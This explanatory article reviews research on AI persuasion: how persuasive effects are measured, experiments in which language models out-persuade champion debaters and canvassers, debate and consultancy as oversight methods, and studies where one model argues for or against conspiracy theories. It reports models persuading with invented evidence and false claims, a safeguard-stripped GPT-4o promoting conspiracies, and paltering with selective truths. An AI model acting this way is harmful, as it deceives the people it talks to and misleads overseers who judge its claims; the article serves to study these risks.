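# Who wins when an AI persuades, against people and against another AI

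## How a contest of persuasion is measured

AI persuasion is the use of an AI system to change what a person believes, prefers or does by arguing with them. Nearly all of these systems today are large language models, such as ChatGPT and Claude, which learn from very large amounts of text to hold a written conversation on almost any subject. Political campaigns, charities, shops and health services have reason to care whether these models argue better than people do. So do people who work on AI safety, because someone checking an AI system's work often has little evidence besides the system's own account of it.

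Whether the AI "wins" depends on the contest, and it is easy to run three different ones together.

Most often, an AI system and a human persuader try to change the opinions of similar listeners in separate conversations. Each listener talks to only one of them, and researchers compare how far the two groups' opinions moved. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) used this design to compare AI systems with champion debaters and professional canvassers. The AI wins if it moves its listeners further than the humans move theirs. This result does not show how the AI would do on a stage, with both sides speaking to the same audience.

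In a debate, two AI systems argue for opposite answers to a question and a judge, either a person or a weaker model, picks one. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) studied debate as a way for people to supervise systems that know more than they do. Because the question has a correct answer, researchers can record both which system won and whether the judge chose correctly.

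An AI can also argue against the listener, with no rival persuader. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had students answer questions about physics, probability and logic, then talk with a model that argued for an assigned answer, right or wrong. The benchmark is each student's earlier answer.

### The standard experiment

Most published figures for persuasion come from randomised experiments in which listeners rate their attitudes before and after a conversation. In Hackenburg and colleagues' version, a listener first rates a policy stance on three items, each from 0 to 100, and the mean is the starting attitude. Software then randomly assigns the listener to an AI persuader, a human persuader or a control conversation. The listener and partner exchange text for two to ten turns; the median persuasive conversation took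 six turns and 14 minutes. Nobody tells the listener whether the partner is human. Afterwards, the listener answers the same three items.

Random assignment makes the groups alike, apart from chance, in politics and every other trait, so a later difference between them comes from the conversations as long as people stay in the study. Between 3.5% and 5% of matched listeners left before the final measurement, and in two of the four experiments the human persuaders' groups lost more people than the others. Hackenburg and colleagues therefore recalculated the gap under pessimistic assumptions about who had left, and it stayed above zero.

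The control group talks to ChatGPT-4o about a neutral topic, which researchers call an active control. A control group is needed because people who answer the same question twice in half an hour often give different numbers, whether or not anyone has argued with them. Having the group chat rather than simply wait also matches the time and effort of a conversation. However, an active control cannot correct for the fact that listeners who have just heard the case for a policy, unlike those in the control group, can guess which way the researchers expect their rating to go.

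The persuasive effect is the average shift towards the persuader's side, compared with the control group. In an invented example, ten listeners rate the statement that their city should charge drivers to enter the centre, and an AI system then argues for the charge.

| Listener | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H | I | J | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 10 | 20 | 25 | 30 | 40 | 45 | 55 | 60 | 70 | 85 | 44 |
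| After | 18 | 30 | 34 | 40 | 47 | 49 | 62 | 66 | 75 | 89 | 51 |

The mean rises by 7 points. Ten control listeners, who chatted about cooking, also averaged 44 at the start and averaged 46 at the end. Two of the 7 points would presumably have come without any argument, which leaves a persuasive effect of 5. If human persuaders with ten listeners of their own had an effect of 3, the AI's advantage over them is 2 points.

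Real groups never start at exactly the same mean, so researchers fit a regression, in its simplest form:

after = a + b × before + effect × (1 if persuaded, 0 if control)

The term b accounts for second ratings mostly following first ones, so the effect is the difference that remains between two listeners who gave the same first rating. Hackenburg and colleagues add terms for the policy issue, the number of conversations a listener has already had, and the individual persuader and listener. The persuader term matters because twenty conversations with one debater are not twenty independent tests of debaters.

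If 50 is the line between opposing the charge and supporting it, nobody in the table changed sides. The same six listeners are below 50 before and after, even though the mean has crossed the line. If the same 70 points of total movement had come from listener B alone, going from 20 to 90, the effect would still be 5 points, but 10% of the group would have changed sides. If E and F had risen 35 points each instead, it would be 20%. An average shift of 5 points is compatible with all three outcomes, so it doesn't mean that 5% of people changed their minds. The two are easy to confuse because papers often report such shifts in "percentage points" when they mean points on the rating scale. Hackenburg and colleagues separately count how many initial opponents ended up in support, which is probably the more useful number for a referendum campaign.

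### Ratings, choices and actions

Some experiments count what people do instead of measuring attitudes on a scale. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, recorded whether people picked a sponsored book out of five on offer. Random picking would give 20%. The share who chose a sponsored book ranged from 61.1% in the highest condition to 22.4% in the lowest, which is too close to 20% to distinguish from chance. Because these percentages are shares of people, the 39-point gap between those two conditions can't be compared directly with a 5-point shift in attitude.

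A change in people's attitude ratings does not reliably predict what they will do. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) found that AI conversations could raise the share of people signing a real petition by more than 10 percentage points, but found no correlation between the effect on support for a petition and the effect on signing it.

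Even within one experiment, the choice of measure can decide whether an effect is statistically significant. Jones and colleagues used two measures. Persuader success is whether the listener ends up choosing the persuader's answer, and confidence change is how far the listener's confidence moves towards that answer. They compared an adviser that had been right on all four earlier questions with one that had been right on half. The adviser with the perfect record moved confidence 14 points further (p = .026), but the difference in persuader success, with 84 students, was not significant at the usual threshold (p = .086). A yes-or-no measure discards a lot of information, so it takes more people to detect an effect.

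Wardle, Brown and Scales (2026) criticise the whole design in *A Research Agenda for Studying LLM-Powered Persuasion Technology to Mitigate Misinformation*. They argue that two ratings in one session capture short-term attitude change but miss how people understand the chatbot and resist it. They draw on transcripts from an earlier experiment in which a chatbot argued with people who believed conspiracy theories. Some participants dismissed it as naive, or as a machine that would believe anything official. A rating would not distinguish these participants from those who found the evidence weak. Wardle and colleagues accept that randomised experiments are good at establishing cause, and their objection seems to be less about whether an effect occurred than about why it did and how long it will last.

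### Winning and being right

When a question has a correct answer, researchers need to measure whether people moved towards it, as well as how far they moved. The debate literature has separate measures for whether people moved towards the correct answer.

The win rate is the share of contests in which the judge picks a given debater's answer, whether or not it was right. Some answers are easier to defend than others, so Khan and colleagues run each match-up twice with the sides swapped and take the average. A debater whose average is above one half is the more persuasive of the pair. To rank many debaters at once they convert win rates into Elo ratings, the scale chess players use, on which

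expected win rate = 1 / (1 + 10^((opponent's rating − own rating) / 400))

and a lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of the time. None of this requires an answer key. Judge accuracy does: it is the share of contests in which the judge picks the true answer. The truth advantage is the extra success a persuader has when arguing for a true claim and not a false one.

Win rate, judge accuracy and truth advantage are related by simple algebra. Suppose a debater holds the true answer in half its contests and the false one in the other half. Call its win rate T when it holds the true answer and F when it holds the false one. Its overall win rate is (T + F) / 2. The judge is right whenever the debater wins with the true answer or loses with the false one, so judge accuracy is (T + 1 − F) / 2, or 1/2 + (T − F) / 2. Overall win rate depends on the sum of T and F, while judge accuracy depends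 on their difference, the truth advantage. Either can therefore rise while the other falls, as these invented debaters show.

| Debater | Wins with true answer (T) | Wins with false answer (F) | Win rate | Truth advantage | Judge accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modest | 80% | 40% | 60% | 40 points | 70% |
| Skilled | 90% | 70% | 80% | 20 points | 60% |
| Irresistible | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0 points | 50% |

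The skilled debater argues either side better than the modest one, but its advantage is larger on the false side, and listening to it makes the judge less accurate. Against the irresistible debater, the judge does no better than chance.

Khan and colleagues observed this pattern in consultancy, their comparison procedure, in which a single AI argues for one answer, right or wrong, to a judge who hears no opponent. They made consultants more persuasive by generating several arguments and keeping the one that a second model rated most convincing. As the consultants' win rate rose, judge accuracy fell. The strongest model they used, GPT-4-Turbo, is now old. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) reports a similar result for claims about Covid and climate. Models acting as judges became more accurate when the consultant was right and much less accurate when it was confidently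 wrong. When two copies of one model debate each other, the model's win rate is 50% by construction, so only judge accuracy is informative.

The size of the truth advantage in practice is unsettled. Debaters in Khan and colleagues' experiments did better when they argued for the correct answer. Jones and colleagues, whose listeners were students with a single adviser, found limited evidence of any advantage, and only among listeners who were already very confident in their own answer. One plausible reason for the difference is that Khan and colleagues' judges heard a rival debater and could see which quotations were genuine, while the students had no such help.

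### Project Debater and the first comparisons

The best-known early contest used an audience vote. IBM started work in 2012 on Project Debater, described in *An autonomous debating system* (Slonim, Bilu and colleagues, 2021). The system used separate modules, rather than a single language model, to search some 400 million newspaper articles for arguments, draw on a stock of general-purpose ones, match rebuttals to the opponent's speech and assemble its speeches. On 11 February 2019 in San Francisco, it argued for subsidising preschools against Harish Natarajan, a former European debating champion. Each side had 15 minutes to prepare and ten minutes to speak. The audience voted before and after the debate, and the side that gained more votes won.

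Support for the subsidy fell from 79% to 62% and opposition rose from 13% to 30%, according to The Jakarta Post's *IBM says AI debate loss is still a win* (2019), so Natarajan won. VentureBeat's *IBM's AI takes on world class debater in argument about preschool* (2019) reported an apparent draw in minds changed, with 17 percent on each side. That misreads the result by counting a single swing twice, once as the 17 points one side lost and again as the 17 points the other gained. The vote was also flawed, as Slonim and colleagues point out. With 79% already in favour, the machine could win over only 21% of the audience, while Natarajan could win over 87%. The machine won on another measure. Carville and Kahn's *IBM's AI 'Miss Debater' Was Strong on Facts, Short on Emotion* (2019) reported that spectators said it had done more to enrich their knowledge.

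One evening's result proves little either way. According to Scientific American's *An IBM AI Debates Humans*, Project Debater had won one debate and nearly tied another in 2018. Slonim and colleagues' broader test covered 78 topics. Crowd workers scored opening speeches without knowing who or what had produced them, and they rated Project Debater above every other automatic system but significantly below expert human debaters. Those scores measure how good a speech seemed, not whether anyone changed their mind.

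Language models then replaced systems of this kind, and by 2025 there were enough direct comparisons with human persuaders to pool. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled seven studies, with 12 effect estimates and 17,422 participants. To combine different scales, it used Hedges' g, the difference between two group means divided by the standard deviation, with a correction for small samples. The pooled value was 0.02 in the AI's favour, with a 95% interval from −0.048 to 0.093, so AI and human persuaders were about equally persuasive on average. If ratings in a typical study had a standard deviation of 25 points, the difference would be half a point on a 0–100 scale, with an interval from roughly −1 to +2.

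About 76% of the variation between the estimates behind the average was beyond what sampling error would produce. The model, the format and the topic did not explain this variation when tested one at a time, but all three did in a combined analysis. In that analysis, interactive conversations favoured the AI more than static messages (fixed texts that the listener cannot answer) did, and health topics favoured it more than politics did. Hölbling and colleagues warn that the combined analysis may overfit, which is a reasonable concern with six coefficients and 12 data points. It also found GPT-3 models more persuasive than GPT-4 models, which is a reason to be cautious about its other findings. The evidence was also old and mostly not conversational. The search closed in May 2025, the models ranged from GPT-3 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and seven of the 12 estimates came from static messages.

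Later studies of conversation found AI more persuasive than people. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) reports an advantage over people who were earning bonuses for success. An early version of that paper was among the seven. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) reports in its review of the field that AI models can also out-persuade political consultants. However, the participants in most of the earlier conversation studies were online crowd workers, and out-persuading them is a fairly weak test.

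## AI against champion debaters and professional canvassers

Professional persuaders and competitive debaters are a harder test for AI. In an early experiment with 4,955 people, *Comparing the persuasiveness of role-playing large language models and human experts* (Hackenburg, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) compared messages GPT-4 wrote in the voice of the US political parties with messages by human persuasion experts. Imitating a party helped little, but GPT-4 was about as persuasive as the experts overall and more persuasive on some issues. The result is dated, since GPT-4 was released in 2023, and it covers only static written messages.

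The 2026 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues moved the comparison between AI and human persuaders to live conversation. The team ran four experiments between October 2025 and May 2026. They preregistered each one by filing their hypotheses and main analyses before collecting data, which makes it harder to pick the most flattering comparison afterwards. In all, 6,923 listeners had 18,978 conversations, and 295 people acted as persuaders. Three experiments measured attitudes, and the fourth measured donations to charity.

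In the attitude experiments, the persuader argued for one of ten UK policies, such as keeping the monarchy, legalising assisted suicide, raising the state pension age or banning social media for under-16s. Each policy statement included the policy's main drawback, so listeners couldn't agree with it without being reminded of the downside. The statement on the monarchy, for instance, mentions the cost to taxpayers and the unelected head of state.

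The researchers ran the conversations in four-hour windows each day so that any listener who logged on could be paired with either a person or a model. Otherwise, the AI systems could have ended up with an easier audience, because people who answer surveys at nine in the evening may differ from those who answer at noon.

The AI models were Claude Opus 4.1 and 4.6, ChatGPT-4o, GPT-5.4, Grok 4.20 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and some were more persuasive than others. The AI side also had some preparation in the attitude experiments, where the researchers told every model to persuade by providing information because that strategy had been the most effective in an earlier experiment.

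### Who the human persuaders were

The weakest opponents were random laypeople from Prolific, an online service researchers use to recruit paid participants. They give a baseline for how well an ordinary person argues when asked. The listeners also came from Prolific and earned about £12 an hour.

The selected laypeople had won a four-round online persuasion tournament, which the researchers preregistered separately. A persuader is less likely to do well in four rounds than in one just by drawing agreeable listeners. The winners then competed for a tiered prize pool.

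The elite debaters had competed at world championship level. The experts' advantages in these experiments included choosing their own issues, researching them in advance, hours of live structured practice and £1,000 cash bonuses. A lack of motivation or preparation is therefore unlikely to explain why the debaters lost.

The professional canvassers were 19 people from a UK fundraising firm, whose median career total was about 10,000 conversations. They earned £140 an hour, received the issues seven days ahead and competed for the same prizes as the tournament winners.

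| Human persuaders | Where they came from | AI's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | Prolific | 8.2 |
| Selected laypeople | Winners of a four-round online tournament | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | World championship debating | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | World championship debating | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | UK fundraising firm | 5.9 |

The AI systems beat every group. Canvassers moved listeners 6.9 points more than the control conversation did. The AI systems moved listeners 5.9 points more than the canvassers did, or roughly 12.8 points more than the control. The canvassers' effect was therefore a little over half of the AI's.

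Skill clearly helps. AI's lead is 8.2 points over random laypeople and 4.6 over champion debaters, so the debaters close somewhat less than half of the gap between an ordinary person and an AI system. The order among the skilled groups is less certain, because the 95% interval for AI's lead over the canvassers, 4.3 to 7.5 points, includes the estimates for both the debaters and the tournament winners.

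A little surprisingly, canvassers with 10,000 professional conversations behind them did no better than the winners of an online tournament. One plausible reason is that they were used to a different medium and different subjects. Canvassers usually ask for support for a cause, generally face to face, but here they had to type about the pension age and Ukraine. The task also differed from what debaters train for, since winning over judges with a speech is a different skill from changing one stranger's private opinion in a chat window. Earlier field experiments by other researchers found that canvassers can durably change political attitudes in extended personal conversations, and these results don't contradict that.

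Hackenburg and colleagues say that experienced salespeople, negotiators and politicians might be more persuasive than champion debaters and professional canvassers. *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* (Linch, 2026), an article for the research organisation Forethought, distinguishes the level of the median professional at a task from peak human level, and gives Bill Clinton in face-to-face political discussion as one example of the peak. World championship debaters are well above the median professional at debating, but how close they come to the human peak at one-to-one persuasion is unknown.

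### Coaching the debaters

The debaters may have been losing because they did not know what works in this format, so Hackenburg and colleagues built a tool to coach them. With it, debaters could practise against the AI that had beaten them, review their own earlier conversations, and see what the AI would have written at the key moments.

AI still led by 4.1 points after the coaching, compared with 4.6 without it. With groups of about this size, a half-point difference could easily be due to chance, so it is unclear whether the coaching helped at all.

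The tool more or less showed the debaters what to write, so the failure probably had less to do with knowing what to write than with writing enough of it. A debater who has seen a better reply still has to produce something like it in the next conversation, about a different objection, while the listener waits. The experiment can't rule out that months of training would do more than this tool did.

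### Slowing the AI down

In the other attempt to close the gap, the researchers held the AI to human throughput, the amount of text a person produces in a given time, rather than making the people better. Their targets, taken from the debaters in the first experiment, were 51 words per message and 92 seconds to reply, or about 33 words a minute.

Delaying the replies was easy. Software drew each waiting time at random from a distribution centred near the debaters' own. Length was harder, because models told to write about 51 words complied only loosely, and some regularly ran over while others fell short. The researchers therefore adjusted the instruction every day, so that the average over the whole experiment would come out right:

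target for the remaining messages = (debater average − share collected × average so far) / (1 − share collected)

If 40% of the messages have been sent and average 60 words, the target for the rest is (51 − 0.4 × 60) / 0.6, or 45 words. Individual messages could still be longer or shorter than a debater's, but the total text in the condition was comparable.

Under these limits the AI lost its lead. The coached debaters tied with it.

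The tie shows that the AI's advantage in these experiments depended on length and speed, since the advantage disappeared without them. Even when writing 51 words at a time, after a wait of a minute and a half, the model was about as persuasive as coached world championship debaters. A tie means only that the data could not separate the two sides, so either could still be ahead by a point or so.

The objection that the conversations were text only is also strongest here. People speak at about 150 words a minute, four or five times as fast as the debaters typed, and an AI system would have to speak at about the same pace for a listener to follow it. If the AI's lead comes from throughput, it should shrink a good deal when both sides talk, and a debater's training should matter more. None of the four experiments tested this. Hackenburg and colleagues doubt that speech would let the humans catch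 up. They cite other researchers' studies, in which political video was only slightly more persuasive than text and attentive, non-judgmental listening over video added nothing. However, those studies are about warmth and presence, and seem to have little bearing on speed.

### Is it the number of claims?

Longer and faster messages could persuade for several reasons. Hackenburg and colleagues favour the explanation that the AI gives listeners more facts, or at least more statements that sound like facts. To measure this, they ran every persuader's messages through a program that extracts each fact-checkable claim and then checks it by searching the web. Claim density is the number of such claims in one conversation.

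An unconstrained AI made about 37 claims per conversation, and the constrained AI made about 12. In a conversation of median length, 14 minutes, 37 claims is about one every 23 seconds.

Claim density also correlates with persuasive effect across the different groups. The researchers fitted a line through the averages for 13 conditions, each of which was one class of human persuaders or one version of the AI. Differences in claim density account for 89% of the variation in average persuasive effect (R² = 0.89). The line uses the logarithm of the number of claims, so each doubling is associated with the same gain, whether from 10 claims to 20 or from 20 to 40. The fit is about equally good among the human groups alone (0.89) and among the AI versions alone (0.90), so the correlation doesn't just reflect a difference between people and AI.

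An R² of 0.89 falls well short of proof here. Averaging over hundreds of conversations removes nearly all the differences between individual listeners, which makes the remaining pattern look tidy. In a hypothetical example, if the condition averages had a standard deviation of 3 points and listeners within a condition had one of 18, claim density could explain 89% of the variation between the averages but only about 2% of the variation across all listeners (0.89 × 3² / (3² + 18²) ≈ 0.024). The fit also rests on only thirteen data points, and the separate fits for humans and for AI rest on only a handful each.

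The more serious problem is that the conditions differ in many ways. Groups that make more claims probably also write longer messages, reply sooner, know the subject better and leave fewer objections unanswered. Any of these differences would produce a similar line.

Hackenburg and colleagues also analyzed individual conversations, predicting each listener's final attitude from the logarithm of the number of claims and whether the persuader was human. If the number of claims explains the AI's lead, humans and AIs that make the same number of claims should be equally persuasive, and the results roughly matched this prediction. With the constrained AI left out, a human persuader did 0.9 points worse than an AI that made as many claims (95% interval from 3.0 worse to 1.1 better). With the constrained AI included, a human did 1.4 points better (0.1 worse to 3.0 better).

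Neither difference is statistically significant, which fits the explanation. But the intervals are wide compared with leads of 4 to 8 points, and the first is consistent with up to 3 points of the AI's lead coming from something else. Listeners could also end the conversation at any time after the second turn, so those who were already being persuaded may have stayed longer and heard more claims. Part of the link between claims and persuasion would then exist because persuasion led listeners to hear more claims.

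The constraint experiment is better evidence because it doesn't depend on anyone's choices in this way. Software randomly assigned listeners to the constrained AI or the full version. The constrained versions used the same kind of model and the same strategy as the full version, so the constraint must have made them less persuasive.

The constraint shortened the messages, made the listener wait and cut the number of claims by two thirds, all at once. A 51-word message has room for a claim but little room for an example, a concession or an answer to a second objection. Waiting 92 seconds for each reply might also bore people. The experiment shows that throughput matters, but it cannot show by itself that claims are the part of throughput that affects persuasion.

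The listeners' ratings of their partners slightly support the claims explanation. Listeners who talked to the constrained AI rated the strength of its arguments and how much they had learned about 11.8 points lower each than listeners who talked to the full version. These were the largest drops, as the explanation predicts, but ratings of feeling understood also fell by 6.8 points and enjoyment by 6.4. Listeners rated the constrained AI 7.5 points more human, presumably because it was slower and terser. The support is weak partly because people who found a conversation unpersuasive may rate its arguments lower as a result.

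A cleaner experiment would vary message length, claim density and response time separately. Some listeners would get long messages with few claims, others short messages packed with claims, and others the full-length messages after a 92-second wait. If the short, packed messages kept most of the AI's advantage, claim density would explain it. Hackenburg and colleagues describe their evidence as converging, which seems about right. Throughput is well supported as the cause, and it probably works by delivering more claims, but that question is still open.

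### Whether to be reassured

Tom Stafford, a psychologist at the University of Sheffield, welcomes the explanation that AI persuades by producing facts rather than by some sinister magic. In a commentary that Techdirt's *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans, Including Professional Canvassers And World Championship Debaters* (2026) quotes at length, he argues that if persuasion needs evidence, what people can be talked into is limited by what someone can reasonably claim about the world.

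In *Language models are persuasive*, Stafford discusses a study of UK adults in which information-based arguments were more persuasive than techniques drawn from decades of psychology, such as recasting a policy in terms of the listener's own moral values. Tailoring the message to the individual added only a little. Models that persuade with information, as a well-informed friend would, are less frightening than they would be if they relied on some secret method.

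However, the program counts false claims as well as true ones. In the experiments with debaters and canvassers, some models were more accurate on average than the human persuaders, and others were far less accurate. If listeners cannot tell false claims from true ones, a false claim may persuade about as well as a true one within a single conversation, and the limit that Stafford relies on would not exist.

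Stafford himself reports a finding from the earlier UK study that points the same way. The more persuasive models tended to be less accurate, but telling a model to persuade regardless of the truth did not make it more persuasive. Lying did not make it less persuasive either, and a persuader under pressure to make many claims will make some bad ones if nothing restrains it. Stafford compares this to bullshit in the philosopher's sense, which is talk produced without regard for whether it is true.

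His answer is that people will stop trusting models that mislead them, and the persuasive effect will fade. That could well be true of an assistant somebody uses every day. It is harder to see how this would happen in a one-off conversation with an unknown partner, where the listener may never learn which claims were wrong. A persuader can also mislead without saying anything false, by selecting true statements that all favour one side, which is called paltering. A program that checks claims one at a time would find no errors in 37 such statements.

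Hackenburg and colleagues fairly point out that human advocates are also selective and misleading. Whether listeners are better or worse informed depends on how the AI compares with the persuasion it replaces, and that varies by model.

### Asking for money

People can easily report a change in attitude because moving a slider has no consequences for them, so the fourth experiment asked for money. Hackenburg and colleagues recruited 18 canvassers from the firm AppcoUK to raise money for Save the Children, a cause the canvassers knew. The firm had raised £824,297 for the charity from 22,583 donors between 2016 and 2023.

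The study gave each listener a £1 bonus. After talking to a canvasser, an AI system or a control chatbot, the listener could give any part of it to Save the Children and keep the rest. The conversations were shorter than in the other experiments, with a median of five turns and ten minutes. The AI was Claude Opus 4.6, instructed to explain concretely what a donation achieves. The canvassers again earned £140 an hour and competed for prizes.

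Compared with the control conversation, the AI raised donations by 21.3 pence and the canvassers by 6.6 pence. The claim that AI was more than three times as effective is based on the ratio of these two increases, which is 3.2.

That ratio is uncertain because the canvassers' effect, which is its denominator, is small and imprecisely estimated. In the June version of the paper, the AI's effect was 17.2 pence and the canvassers' was 6.4 pence, a ratio of 2.7, but the 95% interval for the canvassers' effect ran from 0.0 to 12.8 pence. The AI would be less than twice as effective if the canvassers' true effect were 12 pence, and about ten times as effective if it were 2 pence. The difference between the two effects is steadier, and in both versions the AI raised clearly more money. It was 10.8 pence in the June version, with an interval from 6.4 to 15.1, and 14.7 pence in the revision.

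According to the June analysis, the share of listeners who donated was 6.0 percentage points higher with the AI than with the canvassers, and the average gift among donors was 12.9 pence larger. The comparison of gift sizes is not strictly fair, because the people who gave after talking to the AI are a somewhat different group from those who gave after talking to a canvasser.

Why the AI got people to donate is less clear than why it changed attitudes. The same group's earlier work on petitions had found that information-dense conversations are less effective at getting people to act. The researchers chose the AI's instructions accordingly, because information about what a donation achieves had moved people to act in that work, while general facts about the issue had been less effective. The number of claims the AI makes, which explains attitude change well, may therefore not explain donations.

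Listeners also answered 14 questions about seven ways their partner might have moved them to give, and the AI scored higher on all seven. The largest gap, 15.0 points, was on implementation intentions (helping someone make a concrete plan to act), followed by 12.6 points on commitment escalation (working up from small requests to larger ones). Both gaps were larger than the 10.3 points on impact information, which the AI was instructed to provide. Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that the AI does better across a broad range of methods. They may be right, but the lead on all seven may partly reflect that people who enjoyed a conversation and gave more money afterwards rate everything about it more highly.

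The stakes were also low. Participants had received the pound from the researchers minutes earlier, and giving it away is easier than taking out a bank card or signing up for a monthly payment. AppcoUK's record for Save the Children works out at about £36 per donor. The experiment doesn't show whether an AI would beat a canvasser at getting that much from a stranger, on the phone or on a doorstep.

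### Five to ten months later

The revised paper adds a follow-up from September 2026, in which the researchers measured attitudes again five to ten months after the conversations. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4.

About 15% of the AI's effect remained, compared with about 5% of the humans'. The AI was still ahead, but its lead had shrunk from 5.6 points to 1.5.

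This is roughly what Stafford expected before anyone had the numbers. Whatever led a person to an opinion, such as friends, newspapers or their own circumstances, is still there after the conversation and continues to influence them. In a live political argument, the other side will also be trying to persuade them. Two measurements cannot show when the effect shrank. It might have halved every couple of months, or most of it might have vanished in the first week, leaving a small remainder that lasts.

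A conversation a few days before a vote could keep much of its effect until polling day if the effect fades slowly, but very little if it fades quickly. This hardly matters to a charity, which keeps a donation even if the donor later loses interest. Decay is therefore a much stronger reason to discount the results on attitudes than the result on donations, at least for single gifts.

### From a paid conversation to an ordinary one

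Everyone in these experiments had agreed to talk and was paid for it. This is a reasonable way to compare persuaders, because both sides get the same willing audience, but it is a poor guide to how many people either side would reach outside an experiment. In the commentary that Techdirt quotes, Stafford stresses that people can choose whether to open themselves to persuasion at all, and notes that the studies asked participants for 14 minutes of conversation. Hackenburg and colleagues agree that this much attention is hard to get outside a paid study.

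A message's total effect depends on its reach multiplied by its persuasiveness, so a very persuasive conversation that few people have can matter less than a weak message that everyone sees. If 1% of a population had a 14-minute conversation with a campaign's chatbot, and each of them moved by 12.9 points, the population's average shift would be 0.13 points. An advertisement that moved people by only half a point but reached 60% of the population would shift the average by 0.3 points. These numbers are invented, but the chatbot would have a much larger effect than the advertisement only under extreme assumptions about how many people are willing to talk to it.

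Simon (2026), who studies the effects of AI on society at Oxford, makes the same distinction between being able to persuade and having influence in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*. Simon accepts that the models have become very good at persuasion but argues that turning this into real-world influence may be harder. Linch thinks current systems out-persuade professionals in the laboratory but probably not in the world. Linch's definition of persuasion also goes beyond a single conversation about a policy to include building relationships, capturing attention and shaping what a whole group takes for granted. The experiments with debaters and canvassers measure none of these.

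The listeners also didn't know whether their partner was a machine, while people outside a study often would. Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which labelling messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive. That is some evidence that the result would hold if listeners were told, although reading a labelled message is a smaller commitment than starting a long conversation with a chatbot meant to persuade.

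The persuaders and listeners were also strangers, whereas much of the text that changes people's minds in daily life comes from friends, family or a doctor. A friend has a reputation with the listener that a stranger cannot build in 14 minutes. Existing relationships could favour human persuaders, or eventually an AI assistant that someone has used and trusted for a year, but the experiments did not test either possibility.

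The benefit of using an AI depends on what it replaces. A campaign that swaps its canvassers for a chatbot gains only the difference between their effects, which was 5.9 points in these conditions and would be smaller a few months later. If the chatbot instead talks to people no canvasser would have reached, the campaign gains the whole effect, nearly 13 points on the day of the conversation. Hackenburg and colleagues list how often AI persuasion replaces other persuasion as an open question.

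## One model arguing for and against the same conspiracy theory

The debaters and canvassers argued about policy questions that have no correct answer, such as whether Britain should keep its monarchy. Their experiments therefore could not show whether a persuader does better when its claims are true. Researchers can test this with conspiracy theories, because most of the ones people name are false and the same model can argue either side to similar listeners.

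The research began by testing only the true side, with the model arguing against conspiracy theories. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024), GPT-4 Turbo, a model that is now old, talked with 2,190 Americans who believed a conspiracy theory, across two experiments. Participants first described their theory and the evidence for it in their own words. The model then argued against that evidence for three rounds or, in the control group, talked about something unrelated. Its arguments lowered belief by 16.8 points more than the control conversation in the first experiment and by 12.3 points more in the second. A professional fact-checker rated 128 of the model's claims and found 127 true and one misleading.

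In the first experiment the effect had not detectably faded after two months, but the AI's effect on policy attitudes had mostly gone after five to ten months. The longer delay may explain some of the difference, and people probably also hear new arguments about the pension age more often than about the moon landing.

The journal *Science* has since published an expression of concern, a warning to readers that stops short of a retraction. Phelan's *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* describes inconsistencies in how the researchers screened participants and difficulty reproducing some reported values from the public dataset. The researchers say a reanalysis upholds their findings, according to Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*. The exact 2024 figures deserve some caution, but later experiments with new participants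 found the same basic effect.

### The same model on both sides

The 2024 paper left open whether AI is as persuasive for false claims as for true ones. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) tested this in four studies, reported in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*. The first three used GPT-4o, a 2024 model, with 2,724 Americans. The fourth used newer models with another 1,272.

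Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated how likely it was to be true, from 0 to 100. Only people who answered between 25 and 75 continued. Software then randomly assigned them an AI that argued either for or against the theory. The researchers chose unsure people because committed believers and committed sceptics differ in many other ways. If an AI moved believers further than sceptics, the believers might just have been easier to persuade.

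An automated fact-check rated 91% of the theories false and 2% true, so the AI arguing against a theory was usually on the true side. In Studies 1 and 2, both persuaders had instructions to make the most compelling case they could and were allowed to invent evidence.

Study 1 used a version of GPT-4o that the research organisation FAR.AI had trained to drop its safeguards. Belief in the theory rose by 13.6 points when the model argued for it and fell by 12.1 when the model argued against it. Study 2 used the standard GPT-4o, whose safeguards made little difference, since the model still argued for the theory in 97% of the conversations where the researchers told it to. Belief rose by 11.9 points when the model argued for the theory and fell by 12.9 when it argued against.

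The truth advantage, which is the fall in belief minus the rise, was −1.5 points in Study 1 (95% interval −4.0 to 1.0) and +1.0 points in Study 2 (95% interval −1.7 to 3.6). A small advantage is still possible, but a large one in average belief is unlikely for this model and these listeners.

Neither study had a control group, because earlier experiments had found that unrelated conversations barely changed belief. This is reasonable, but even a small drift in ratings can distort a comparison of two opposite shifts. If ratings would have fallen by one point without any argument, the real effects in Study 1 would be 14.6 points up and 11.1 down, and the gap between them would be 3.5 points instead of 1.5.

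The averages also don't show that large changes of mind were more common when the AI argued against the theory. In Study 1, 16% of listeners moved at least 40 points when it argued against the theory, compared with 7% when it argued for it. When the AI argued for the theory, the result was more often a small increase in belief. Costello and colleagues suggest that truth may have an advantage in the larger changes.

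Some of this difference probably comes from the rating scale. Listeners started at 55 on average, and someone who starts at 65 can fall by 40 points but cannot rise by 40. The published effect sizes imply that starting ratings had a standard deviation of about 11 points. If they roughly followed a bell curve, about 90% of listeners had room for a 40-point fall and about 67% had room for a 40-point rise. That alone would make large falls about a third more common than large rises, but they were more than twice as common, so some of the difference is probably real.

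### Newer models

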